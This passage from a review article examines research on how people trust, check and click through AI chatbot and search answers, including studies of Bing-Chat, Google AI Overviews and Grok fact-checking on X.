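Three other studies found people changing their habits to suit AI, or at least using it with more care than Talia did. The studies involved 93 people in total, none of them chosen at random, so a count such as "7 of 36" can't be read as a rate for chatbot users in general. Two of the studies were published in 2026, but their data came mostly from 2023.

Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari (2026) observed 30 adults at the Technion, a university in Israel, between June and August 2023 for *When the source is a bot*. Xu and colleagues did their fieldwork that same summer, so any difference between the results cannot come from people having had longer to learn. The tool is a more likely reason. Participants in the Technion study used Microsoft's Bing-Chat, now called Copilot, which already searched the web and listed its sources.

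The researchers asked participants to advise a friend who was short of money and considering an expensive juice detox. Half researched the question on Google first and then on Bing-Chat, and the other half did the reverse. Everyone then chose a second dilemma from a list that included childhood vaccines and radiation from wireless routers, and used the two tools in the opposite order from the first time.

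On both tools, most people judged claims by whether they sounded plausible or fitted what they already knew (25 of 30 on Google and 27 on Bing-Chat). Their use of other sources differed more between the tools. On Google, everyone consulted at least three sources, and 23 went to official ones such as the health ministry or a healthcare provider. On Bing-Chat, half clicked the links it supplied to check whether it had summarised those pages correctly.

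Opening Bing-Chat's links is a sensible check, but it shows only whether the answer matches the sources Bing-Chat chose, not whether independent pages agree, as comparing sources on Google does. An accurate summary of three websites that sell juice detoxes would have passed. Twelve participants also judged Bing-Chat by the names of the sites it cited, but nobody looked into the sources themselves. One computer science student complained that it had given him news sites when he wanted scientific sources.

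Some habits carried over almost unchanged. Sixteen people used both Google and Bing-Chat to look for support for what they already believed. One man was convinced that disposable bamboo utensils were bad for the environment, so he typed "bamboo utensils disadvantages" into Google and later asked Bing-Chat what their disadvantages were. A dozen people, including him, trusted Bing-Chat because they assumed that a machine would know better or be more objective, which Sundar calls the machine heuristic.

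None of the participants asked Bing-Chat what evidence supported its answer or whether scientists agreed, although the researchers had shown them how beforehand. Dabran-Zivan and colleagues would like people to learn to question chatbots this way. Such questions could help if the reply leads people to a source that they then read, but the reply alone comes from the same system whose answer is in doubt.

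The participants probably checked more than they would have at home, because they had a set task and a researcher was watching. Even so, 26 said in interviews that an author's expertise matters, but only four paid attention to the author during the Google task and only one looked for information about them. In 2010, Hargittai and colleagues found a similar gap between what students said and what they did.

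In *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews, ChatGPT*, Wardle, Urbani and Wang (2025) describe people combining tools more deliberately. In the summer and autumn of 2024, they asked 27 people aged 19 to 80 to think aloud while searching on Google, ChatGPT and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Everyone researched whether the herb St John's wort treats depression, and then a question of their own, such as what to do about a jellyfish sting or a torn meniscus.

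Participants used ChatGPT to get an overview or find the right terms, and then searched for those terms on Google. They checked more when the problem was serious. Of the 27 participants, 23 liked something about ChatGPT's format or speed, but two-thirds worried that it didn't cite sources. Fifteen said they would use information from AI tools that they did not fully trust if it helped them look further. About a third commented on Google's AI search summaries. Five people said they skipped them, one because Google's AI had once recommended eating rocks, and nobody reported ending a search with one.

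Many participants described AI as a "starting point", the same phrase the Americans used in the study by Xu and colleagues. Talia had used it too, but then accepted what Bard told her. A think-aloud session can't settle whether people usually treat AI as a starting point or accept its answers as Talia did, because it partly records what they tell a listener they would do next. The researchers also recruited acquaintances, and about three-quarters of the sample had a degree. Ten people had never used a chatbot before, so their sessions captured first impressions.

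Their care did not always come from understanding the tool. Some thought that ChatGPT just summarises Google, and only five mentioned that training data can affect an answer. Around half trusted an AI answer more when it repeated something they had already seen or heard. Such agreement is good evidence if they had heard it from a doctor, but much weaker if the earlier source and the AI answer draw on the same web pages. As Wardle and colleagues point out, ChatGPT and Google's summaries now link to sources, so the most common complaint would be very different today.

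Private chat histories show how people use AI when no researcher is watching. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 10,536 messages from the ChatGPT accounts of 36 undergraduates at one American university, dating from December 2022 to January 2024. They propose the term "repair literacy" for the ability to work out why an AI answer has failed and get a better one. They argue that students acquire this ability through use, without being taught.

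Some students were good at repairing poor answers. One, working on a chemical engineering problem about a tank, told ChatGPT "you forgot to include the density" and supplied the corrected equation. Others learned to add details to a question when the first answer was too general, or ran the code ChatGPT had written and pasted back the error message. Some simply insisted, as when a student wrote "i said its A, so say that". If the chatbot then agrees, its agreement doesn't show that A is correct.

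People try to repair an answer only after they notice a fault in it. The engineering student knew enough physics to notice that the density was missing, just as Shanvi knew enough to judge an answer about physiotherapy. Only seven of the 36 students showed signs of questioning whether they could rely on an answer, with messages such as "are you sure". None asked ChatGPT whether it could browse the web, which version it was, or whether it stored what they typed. They examined its answers but showed no interest in how it produced them, which may help explain why mistaken ideas about AI persist despite regular use.

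The histories contain only what students typed into ChatGPT, however, so they don't show whether a student checked an answer in a textbook or on Google. More than seven students may therefore have been careful. It is also hard to tell why a student stopped asking about a topic. One student who wanted recent young-adult fiction received a detailed synopsis of *Floodlight*, a novel that ChatGPT had invented and credited to the author Anna Godbersen. When the student asked where to find it, ChatGPT could only suggest bookshops and libraries. The student asked one unrelated question and left. Ammari and colleagues interpret such exits as quiet distrust, but the student may equally have gone to look for the book.

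They also suggest that a warm, polite chatbot makes people less watchful, which they call the "Affective Trust Trap". That would fit with Xu's participants, who enjoyed using a tool that never judged them. Testing this idea would take an experiment that varies the chatbot's friendliness while keeping the content of its answers the same, and these chat histories contain no such comparison.

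## Whether people trust AI answers more or less than web search results

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether people trust an answer less because AI wrote it. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults the same text and changed only its stated source. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand, which made it harder to choose a method afterwards to suit the results.

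That January the researchers had entered nine queries into Google and saved the AI-written answers. Five were about political disputes, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The others were about policies against inflation, jobs replaced by AI, how often adults need vaccines, and the harmful effects of climate change. Every participant rated all nine answers. One group saw them as AI answers, without links. Another saw the same text laid out as a Google featured snippet, the boxed extract from a web page that sometimes appears above the search results. The researchers told this group that AI had not created the text. Four more groups saw the AI answers with something added, such as links or other users' opinions. Each group had about 800 people.

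The experiment measures how the AI name affects the way people judge a finished answer. Participants did not have to choose among ten links or piece an answer together from several pages, as people do in an ordinary web search.

### How Li and Aral measured trust

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the score for bias and averaged the five. Participants who gave a response a high score on one item usually did so on the others, though this was less true of bias. The average measures how credible a response seems, but someone can find a response credible and still check it before acting on it. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the response with a friend interested in the subject.

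The main analysis was a linear regression:

$$Y_{iq} = \alpha_0 + \sum_t \beta_t T_{it} + \gamma X_i + \eta_q + \epsilon_{iq}$$

$Y_{iq}$ is person $i$'s rating of the answer to query $q$, and $\alpha_0$ is a constant. $T_{it}$ equals 1 if person $i$ was in group $t$ and 0 otherwise, so $\beta_t$ is the average difference in ratings between that group and the group that saw plain AI answers. $X_i$ adjusts for age, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, politics and experience with AI. The term $\eta_q$ allows for some answers being more believable to everyone, and $\epsilon_{iq}$ is the remaining variation.

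The table gives the differences from a plain AI answer, in points on the seven-point scale. The p-values in brackets show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large.

| What the group saw | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| The same text as a traditional search result | +0.043 (p = 0.27) | +0.141 (p = 0.02) |
| AI answer with links to references | +0.091 (p = 0.03) | +0.121 (p = 0.04) |
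| AI answer with confidence highlighting | −0.157 (p < 0.01) | −0.179 (p < 0.01) |
| AI answer with social feedback | +0.018 (p = 0.64) | +0.022 (p = 0.68) |
| AI answer with an explanation of the technology | −0.011 (p = 0.77) | +0.011 (p = 0.85) |

### A small and fragile difference

People trusted the text slightly more when they thought it came from traditional search. The difference was 0.043 points, equivalent to one rating in 23 being a point higher. It was only just statistically significant at the 5% level in the main regression.

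The gap in credibility ratings fails a second test, randomisation inference, which produced the p-values in the table. A computer reassigned the participants to groups at random 500 times, and a gap at least that large appeared by chance in 27% of the runs. The two tests probably disagree because each person gave nine ratings. Some people rate everything generously, so nine ratings from one person carry less information than nine from different people, but the regression's margin of error is calculated as if all 44,343 ratings came from different people. Li and Aral report the failed test but still conclude that people trust AI search less on average. The evidence for an effect on sharing is stronger. The AI name made people a little less willing to share an answer, and may have had no effect on how credible they found it.

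People clearly trusted the answer less under the AI name on only one of the nine topics, inflation. That answer was wrong, because Google's AI had mixed in policies for fighting deflation, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes. People were also less willing to share the AI version of the vaccine answer, which gave too narrow an age range for a booster. Perhaps the AI name made some participants read more sceptically and notice mistakes. But it also reduced sharing of the climate answer, in which the researchers noted no error, and nine topics are too few to test the idea.

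People trusted the AI answers more if they had a college degree, had worked in technology or often used generative AI. Republicans trusted the answers more than Democrats and people with neutral views did. Trust showed no clear pattern by age, gender or ethnicity.

The sample may have been more favorable to AI than American adults overall. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and 85% had already used generative AI. Only 9% were 65 or older, compared with 22% of American adults. The choice of queries also matters, because only one of the nine in the experiment asked for practical health information. When Li and Aral ran 11,372 real queries through Google in seven countries in late 2024, AI answers appeared for 51% of those about health.

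### Links, highlighting, feedback and explanations

Links made AI answers more credible, especially to people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry, and Democrats. To test whether link quality mattered, the researchers replaced one link with a bad one in seven of the answers. Five of the replacements were broken, and two led to irrelevant pages. Trust fell by 0.021 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

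Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are hallucinated or broken. Their test was milder than this suggests, since they changed at most one link per answer and never tried an answer whose sources were all invented. Participants who had links made only about a third of a click more per page than those without, so most of them probably left most links unopened and could not have known whether those links were broken. On the first answer, where people clicked more and took longer, a bad link still made no detectable difference.

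Confidence highlighting lowered trust. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere on the web, and orange meant that it had found different content or nothing relevant. Each participant saw some answers with both colours and some with only orange. Li and Aral say that both versions reduced trust, but their figures suggest that nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only answers. Those answers scored 0.338 points lower than answers with both colours, while highlighted answers overall scored 0.157 points lower than plain ones. If people saw the two versions about equally often, they trusted the two-colour answers about as much as plain ones. Some of the drop was warranted, because the researchers had put orange on claims that other web pages contradicted. They did not test green by itself.

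The social feedback was a line stating what percentage of users had found the AI's information on the topic helpful. The percentage was a random number, either between 65 and 95 or between 5 and 35. Trust was 0.213 points lower with the low numbers than with the high ones. Average trust across high and low numbers was about the same as with no feedback, so high numbers probably raised trust about as much as low numbers reduced it. This is the bandwagon heuristic that Sundar described.

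Explanations had no effect on average. The passage participants read, adapted from Google's own description of its AI search, said that the tool's design reduces hallucination but that it can misread sources. After reading it, people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more, and people without a college degree became more willing to share them. A company's explanation can evidently reassure newcomers whether or not a given answer is reliable.

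### What surveys find

Surveys show much larger gaps in trust than this experiment does. According to the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 20% of people across 48 markets trust news from AI chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in news on social media is about as low as trust in chatbots, at 22%, but trust in search engines' answers to news questions is significantly higher. In the UK, only 6% trust chatbots' answers, the lowest share in any market.

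The other 80% don't all distrust chatbots. As Simon notes, many people have no clear or strong view on whether AI output is trustworthy.

The Reuters Institute's chapter on chatbots and news reports that 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Only about one person in ten uses a chatbot for news each week, so the 20% figure for the public as a whole mainly reflects the opinion of people who don't.

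The Reuters Institute's later survey, in nine countries, measured trust among people who had used AI for a particular purpose. Simon reports that 75% of those who had asked AI factual questions trusted the answers, as did 76% of those who had sought advice and 72% of those who had used it to get news. These groups were fairly small, since most people had not used AI for information in the previous week.

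The 20% and the 75% are compatible because they describe different people and different kinds of answer. The 44% and the 72% are harder to reconcile, since both concern people who use AI for news. But the surveys covered different countries at different times of year, and people may rate answers they remember getting more favorably than chatbot news in general. The gap is not evidence that trust rose during 2026.

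Survey respondents and the experiment's participants also judged different things. Respondents who don't use AI chatbots can judge them only by name and reputation, and the Reuters Institute thinks media coverage of AI probably influences their replies. Li and Aral's participants had a finished answer to read, and the name then made little difference.

### Whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust

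The Reuters Institute leans towards the view that trusting chatbots leads people to use them. Trust and use are more closely correlated for chatbots than for social media, both across countries and across individuals. The institute attributes this to how people get news from each. On social media, people come across news while doing other things, so they may see it even if they don't trust it. They have to choose to ask a chatbot for news, and those who don't trust chatbots are unlikely to do so.

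Experience could produce the same pattern. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), a paper on designing AI assistants for search, notes that people in an earlier experiment were more inclined to choose the chat for later tasks once they had seen its strengths. Dropout could also contribute, because someone who gives up on a chatbot after a bad answer becomes a non-user, which raises average trust among the remaining users even if none of them changes their mind.

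All three processes may be at work, and a survey that questions each person once cannot separate them. To do that, researchers would need to follow the same people over time, starting before they first used a chatbot. Frequent AI users in Li and Aral's experiment trusted AI answers more, but that finding has the same problem because the researchers did not assign people to be frequent users. The problem also applies to the Reuters Institute's 2025 finding that trust was concentrated among the major AI brands, with ChatGPT first, because ChatGPT was also the most used.

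*Personality over Precision* (2025) compared daily users of Google with people who used both Google and ChatGPT every day. Of the daily Google users, 83% trusted Google more than ChatGPT, while 58% of those who used both favoured ChatGPT. The second group trusted Google no less than the first, so frequent ChatGPT use seems to go with extra trust in ChatGPT rather than disillusionment with search.

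Even if people come to trust AI by using it, they have not necessarily learned that its answers are right. They see at once whether an answer is quick and clear, but they find out whether it is correct only if they check it or something goes wrong. This may be why most users trust the answers but only a minority give reliability as a reason for using AI.

### The AI name and the answer itself

Li and Aral changed only the name given to the text, but Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) also varied the text itself in *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*. In an online survey of 142 people, some participants read health information written by professionals and others read information generated by a language model. Each person saw some of it labelled as a professional's work and some as AI's, without knowing that the labels could be false.

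Participants trusted the AI-written text more than the professionals' text. They also trusted text labeled as AI-written less than text labeled as a professional's, regardless of who wrote it. It made no difference whether the information was general or about symptoms or treatment. A laboratory study with 40 people supported these results. Labeling an AI answer accurately therefore tends to reduce the trust that its text tends to earn.

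The label seems to have mattered more here than in Li and Aral's experiment, since a survey of 142 people would be unlikely to detect a difference of 0.043 points. One possible reason is that Sun and colleagues showed each person both labels, which invites comparison, while Li and Aral's participants saw only one. Another is that the alternative to AI was a health professional, who has expertise and a reputation that a search result may lack.

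*Label Over Logic?* (2026) gives some support to that second reason. In this experiment, people judged comments, some of them containing faulty arguments, under different source labels. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human and 2.88 for those labelled as AI. Comments with no label scored 2.71, which was not significantly different from the AI score, so the human label raised trust and the AI label did not lower it. These were comments rather than search answers, but Li and Aral's result may have a similar explanation, because they told their traditional search group that AI had not created the text. The small difference they found could reflect added trust in text described as free of AI, rather than reduced trust in AI text.

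Sun and colleagues compared whole texts, so they cannot separate the effect of style from that of content. The AI-written text may have done better because language models write fluently, or because its health information was more complete or better suited to the question. In the second case, readers had good reason to prefer it.

In *ChatGPT vs. Google* (Xu, Feng and Chen, 2023), one group searched with ChatGPT and another with Google. The ChatGPT group rated the quality of the information higher, at an average of 5.90 compared with 4.62 in the Google group, and found their tool more useful and enjoyable. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted their tool. The ChatGPT group also did worse on fact-checking tasks, perhaps because a convenient answer discouraged them from looking further. *Trusting the Search* (2024), a paper on health questions, describes a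 comparison in which ChatGPT scored higher for objectivity and relevance, while Google scored higher for currency and reliability.

Some people mistake ease of use for reliability. One participant in the study by Mayerhofer and colleagues, who had struggled to piece together an answer on earlier tasks, praised the chat for its concise answers and said that with AI "you have much more reliable answers". Other participants knowingly accepted a risk of misinformation in return for less effort. *Can You Tell Me?* sums up this research by saying that people often misplaced their trust because the chat was easy to use and its answers seemed perfect.

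Conversation may raise trust beyond the effect of fluent prose. *Trusting the Search* suggests that a chatbot's replies feel more personal, which could raise trust. In *Personality over Precision*, people who used both tools every day trusted ChatGPT more than daily Google users did, and also saw it as more human-like. This is only a correlation, and people may start to see a personality in a chatbot because they talk to it every day. Conversation cannot explain the results of Li and Aral or of Sun and colleagues, whose participants read fixed texts and could not reply. Xu, Feng and Chen's participants could ask ChatGPT follow-up questions, but they also knew its name, read its prose and found it convenient, so any of these could explain their high rating of its information.

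## How people check AI answers, and how they use AI to check other content

Even people who generally trust AI answers check some of them. CNTI's *Action, Ease & Personalization* interviewed 53 people in India and the United States in October 2025, all of whom used a chatbot at least once a week and followed current events. The interviewees shared their screens, showed how they used chatbots and went back through old conversations. They relied on gut instinct to decide which answers to check, and tended to check an answer if it contradicted their assumptions or if the stakes were high.

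It makes sense to check answers when the stakes are high. For example, people who had asked about their legal rights or a legal procedure confirmed the answer with a government source or a law firm. It is riskier for users to check only when an answer contradicts what they already believe, because they won't notice a problem if the chatbot repeats a false belief they hold. Users who know nothing about a subject, which is often why they ask, have no beliefs for the answer to contradict.

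Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026; first online 2024) interviewed users of generative AI for *Trust it or not* and found a similar pattern. People checked when an answer violated their expectations, when the task called for it, or when the matter affected them personally. Their existing attitudes also affected whether they checked.

Ou and colleagues divide checking methods into internal and external. With internal methods, people judge the answer as it stands, based on the features of the AI tool, whether the content is coherent, or their own knowledge. With external methods, they question the chatbot further, compare the answer with other sources, or try the advice.

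Trying out an AI answer is a better check for some tasks than for others. *When AI Output Becomes Good Enough* (Information Matters, 2026) describes an interview study in which some university students actively verified AI answers, while others accepted whatever seemed good enough for the purpose. Students tended to be more pragmatic about coding and quick summaries. This is often reasonable for code, since running a program shows whether it works at all. A summary can't be tested this way, and a student who hasn't read the original can't see what the summary left out.

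CNTI's interviewees had no common method for checking AI answers. Some checked the answer against a search engine, social media or a person they trusted. Others told the chatbot to use only "verified" or "evidence-based" sources and then assumed that the answer matched those sources. Links also reassured them, though they rarely opened any. Many had received wrong or outdated information from chatbots, but none had stopped using them because of it.

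### When two chatbots agree

Several interviewees in both countries put the same question to two chatbots and compared the replies. This can expose a mistake, because if two answers conflict, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative than it looks. Suppose that each of two chatbots gets 80% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question right. How much their agreement adds depends on whether they go wrong on the same questions:

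| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Chance that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Half shared | 71% | 11% | 86% |
| All shared | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The last column is the chance that both chatbots are right divided by the chance that they agree. In the middle row, a shared cause makes both chatbots wrong on 10% of questions, and each gets another 10% wrong from a separate cause. If they share all their errors, asking the second chatbot adds nothing.

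Developers train different chatbots on much of the same public text, and the chatbots' searches can return the same pages. In June 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked 11 leading chatbots whether flight-tracking data showed China sending cargo planes with military aid to Iran. The claim was false, but six repeated it as fact. Someone who got the claim from one of those six and then asked another of the 11 at random would have had an even chance of getting it again.

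The Decoder describes another case, in which six of ten chatbots repeated an invented story about the speaker of Moldova's parliament. The story came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish disinformation for AI systems to pick up. NewsGuard ran both tests and looks for false claims that are already spreading, so these cases show how chatbots come to share an error, but not how often they do.

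Two sources are independent if each gets its information separately. To check the cargo-plane story, someone could have looked at the flight records and asked the airline, since a mistake in one would not have caused a mistake in the other. Reading two news sites that had copied the same agency report would have been little better than asking two chatbots.

A second chatbot is more useful for catching pure invention. The student who received a synopsis of *Floodlight*, the novel that ChatGPT had made up, could have asked another chatbot for recent young-adult fiction by the same author, since two systems are unlikely to invent the same title by chance. But the student would have had to repeat the original question without naming the book, because asking "What is *Floodlight* about?" might lead the second chatbot to make up a plot as well.

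### What people click when Google shows an AI summary

Interviews record what people say about their checking. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded what people clicked. In January and February 2026, 1,065 American desktop users of the Chrome browser installed an extension that tracked their browsing for two weeks. The researchers assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

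- 396 people used Google as usual.
- For 374 people, the extension removed every AI Overview, Google's name for its AI search summaries, and moved the other results up to fill the space.
- 295 people went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, for every query.

Over 95% of the people who saw the ordinary results page, with or without summaries, noticed no change or weren't sure if there was one. So they had little reason to behave differently for the researchers.

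Agarwal and Sen revised their paper in June 2026. PPC Land's *Researchers find Google AI Overviews cut publisher clicks 39.8%* gives the revised results for searches that triggered a summary:

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden | Effect of showing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.37 | 0.62 | 39.8% fewer |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% | 34.5% more |

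The percentages in the last column come from unrounded figures. The summaries cut clicks by 39.8%, but hiding them raised clicks by about two-thirds, because that increase is relative to the lower number of clicks with summaries shown. The summaries also increased the share of searches that ended without a click by 34.5% in relative terms, or 19 percentage points. Even with the summaries hidden, more than half of searches ended without a click.

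These effects apply only to searches that triggered a summary, about 41% of the total. On the other searches, people in both groups clicked about equally often, as we would expect if the summaries caused the difference. Across all searches, summaries reduced clicks by about 19%, according to the April draft of the paper. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google usually puts them. Summaries lower down made no measurable difference.

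People did not seem to miss the summaries. With or without them, they rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. The number of searches they made didn't detectably change either.

Users of AI Mode clicked even less, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53 for people using Google as usual, and rated their satisfaction more than a point lower. But many dropped out or found a way around AI Mode, so the groups being compared are no longer random. Those who disliked AI Mode most probably left first, so the true ratings are probably even lower.

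### Whether fewer clicks mean less checking

People usually click on an ordinary search result to get an answer. Many of the missing clicks were therefore probably visits that people no longer needed, and counting each one as a skipped check would exaggerate how much people checked before. The students Hargittai and colleagues watched in 2010 opened plenty of pages, but none of them looked into an author's credentials.

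The most direct way to check a summary is to open a page it cites, but people rarely do. In a later article about the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the summaries accounted for about 8% of all clicks. Tech Now's *Google AI Overviews Slash Click-Through Rates Almost in Half* describes an earlier Pew Research Center analysis of browsing by nearly 900 American adults, who clicked a link inside a summary in 1% of the cases where one appeared.

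Some of the clicks on ordinary results may have been checks, though. Before the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how comfortable they were using AI tools to find information. According to the April draft, comfortable users clicked 0.14 fewer times per search than the others when a summary appeared. This difference almost disappeared when the extension hid the summaries, so the less comfortable users had no general habit of clicking more. When a summary appeared, they may have been checking it or ignoring it, and the records don't show which.

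People who read a summary instead of visiting a web page may also miss warning signs they would have noticed without trying to check anything. A visitor can see that a page is ten years old, or that the site recommending a juice detox also sells one. Someone who reads only the summary misses these signs unless the software includes them. Google has argued that the clicks people still make after seeing a summary are of higher quality. If summaries mainly removed brief, pointless visits, the remaining visits should have been longer on average, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in time spent on the page, quick exits or use of the back button.

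They did not test whether people ended up with correct answers. The satisfaction ratings don't show this either, because people can be happy with a wrong answer they never check.

### How many people click through from chatbots

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news source. 4% said they always or often do so from an AI chatbot, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. The 4% is a share of all respondents, not just chatbot users, so it doesn't show that 96% of chatbot users ignore the sources.

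The 4% who regularly click through are a share of all survey respondents, only 9% of whom use chatbots for news. The rate among those users is therefore about 44% (4 ÷ 9). Because the 4% and 9% are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 37% to 53%.

The 19% for search has the same problem in reverse. Many more people use search engines for news, so a higher share of all respondents will click through from them even if individual users click no more often. Without knowing how many respondents use search for news, we can't tell which group clicks more.

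The 44% is also self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that people may misremember or give the answer that sounds responsible. In the experiment that Science News Explores described, only about a quarter of participants clicked any of the chatbot's links. One figure measures a habit with news and the other a single session, but the gap fits the usual pattern, in which people report more checking than researchers observe.

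People who click through from chatbots seem to be checking more often than those who click through from search or social media. They are more likely to say they want to verify the news or find out about its source, and less likely to say they want more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media).

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

People also use chatbots to check what they find elsewhere. In a Reuters Institute survey, a third of those who use chatbots for news, or about 3% of all respondents, ask them whether a source is reliable. Some of the people CNTI interviewed turned to a chatbot when they doubted a story.

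This kind of checking is easiest to observe on X, where anyone can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and receive a public reply. *@Grok Is This True?*, by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counted about 1.7 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok or its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025, which was 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans than about posts by Democrats.

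Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, used software to classify 169,137 requests to Grok by purpose. The requests were in many languages and dated from the spring of 2025, and 17.8% of them sought verification. More than three-quarters of the users in the sample tagged Grok only once. Half of Grok's replies had 44 views or fewer, so an answer usually reached few people besides the person who had asked.

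When people asked Grok to check posts, it rated them true about as often as false. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Among the posts for which they had an answer, Grok rated 40% true and 38% false, gave a mixed verdict on 20% and declined to judge 2%. Counting only the clear verdicts, it rated 51.4% true.

These are Grok's own verdicts, so the real share may differ. Wack and Warren had Perplexity check a sample of the posts. Where it reached a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, but this check compares two chatbots, so it has the weakness described above. Some users may also not have doubted the posts they asked about. Some tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post, and software classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or containing no question. Excluding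 such requests raised the share of posts Grok rated true only slightly, to 53.2%.

If about half of the doubted posts are true, a good check has to confirm true posts as well as flag misleading ones. X's other system, Community Notes, can't publicly confirm a post. Volunteers write notes about posts and other volunteers rate them, but X displays a note only if its writer called the post misleading. Volunteers wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X showed none of them.

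Grok is also much faster. It typically answered within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared more than seven hours after the first request to Grok. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about ever displayed a note, and just 55 of those 968 posts had one before somebody asked.

Grok's answers were quick, but only 30% named a source or gave a link. Another 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 10% gave no evidence. Asking Grok resembles lateral reading in that the person looks beyond the post, but they usually can't trace the answer to its source.

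*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) sets out the instructions for an AI system that drafts Community Notes for posts on X. The system must check whether the post is a joke, search for sources that support or refute it, and return nothing if the evidence is too thin. Volunteers rate the note before X displays it.

### How accurate these checks are

In an early version of their study, Renault, Mosleh and Rand compared the chatbots' verdicts on 100 posts with those of professional fact-checkers. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. Both agreed significantly less often than the fact-checkers did with one another (64.0%).

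Wack and Warren cite newer results from the same project, which now covers 188 posts. In this larger sample, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). That is a low standard, because the fact-checkers often disagreed. But many of the posts were evidently hard to classify, so Grok's disagreements with fact-checkers were not all mistakes.

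Language models did worse on a harder test. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. The models had to match PolitiFact's ratings, which make fine distinctions between degrees of accuracy. Stanford Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models working from their training alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives each rating category equal weight, so a model can't score well by getting only the most common ones right.

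Web search and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem. Giving the models good evidence selected by the researchers helped much more. That is encouraging for organisations that can build a collection of reliable fact-checks, but a person who tags Grok under a post cannot control what it retrieves. The low scores also overstate the problem for someone who only wants to know whether a claim is broadly true, because confusing two neighbouring ratings counts as an error.

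### Breaking news

Chatbots have been least dependable just after an event, when false claims can spread before anyone has published a reliable account. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from the first days of the war in June 2025 and found Grok's answers inaccurate and contradictory. Grok and Perplexity also told users on X that the story about Chinese cargo planes was true, and Perplexity cited "multiple credible reports". When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, fake footage flooded X, which pays users based on how much attention their posts attract. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* describes how Grok added to the confusion.

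Grok can also cast doubt on something real. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"* describes a case in which the American broadcaster MSNBC used footage from October 2025 and Grok wrongly dated it to 2017. Grok cited several fact-checks that did not exist and a proposed Community Note, which volunteers had not approved and which contained no evidence for the date. Anyone who checked Grok's answer against the note would have found that they agreed, because Grok had relied on the note. Two days later, Grok was giving the right year.

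Publishing a correction doesn't always change every chatbot's answer. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several chatbots about false claims before and after publishing an article debunking each one. In one case, about AI-generated images of Earth, Grok and one of Google's Gemini models later used the article to answer correctly, but two other Gemini models were still wrong.

The most recent test is more favourable. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), published in August, NPR worked with NewsGuard on 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. The chatbots did surprisingly well. Newer models may be better at this, but some of the stories had been circulating since December 2025, so reliable reports had plenty of time to appear. The result is therefore reassuring about known propaganda, but it is weaker evidence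 of how chatbots would handle a video posted an hour ago.

Indicator's *Who gets Grokked the most?* makes a similar distinction. It advises strongly against relying on Grok for a single verdict on fast-moving news or images of conflict, although Grok's answers may be right more often than wrong over many posts. It suggests treating a large number of "is this true" replies as a sign that a post deserves attention. Wack and Warren's figures are a reason for caution, because a post that many people doubt may well be accurate.

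### What AI fact-checks do to belief

Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans and found that their beliefs became more accurate, by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checking. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

Fact-checks still seem to help when people know that AI was involved. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury (2024) ran three online experiments with 3,978 people in total. They presented fact-checks as done either by humans or with AI. In both cases, the fact-checks improved discernment, meaning they widened the gap between belief in true items and belief in false ones.

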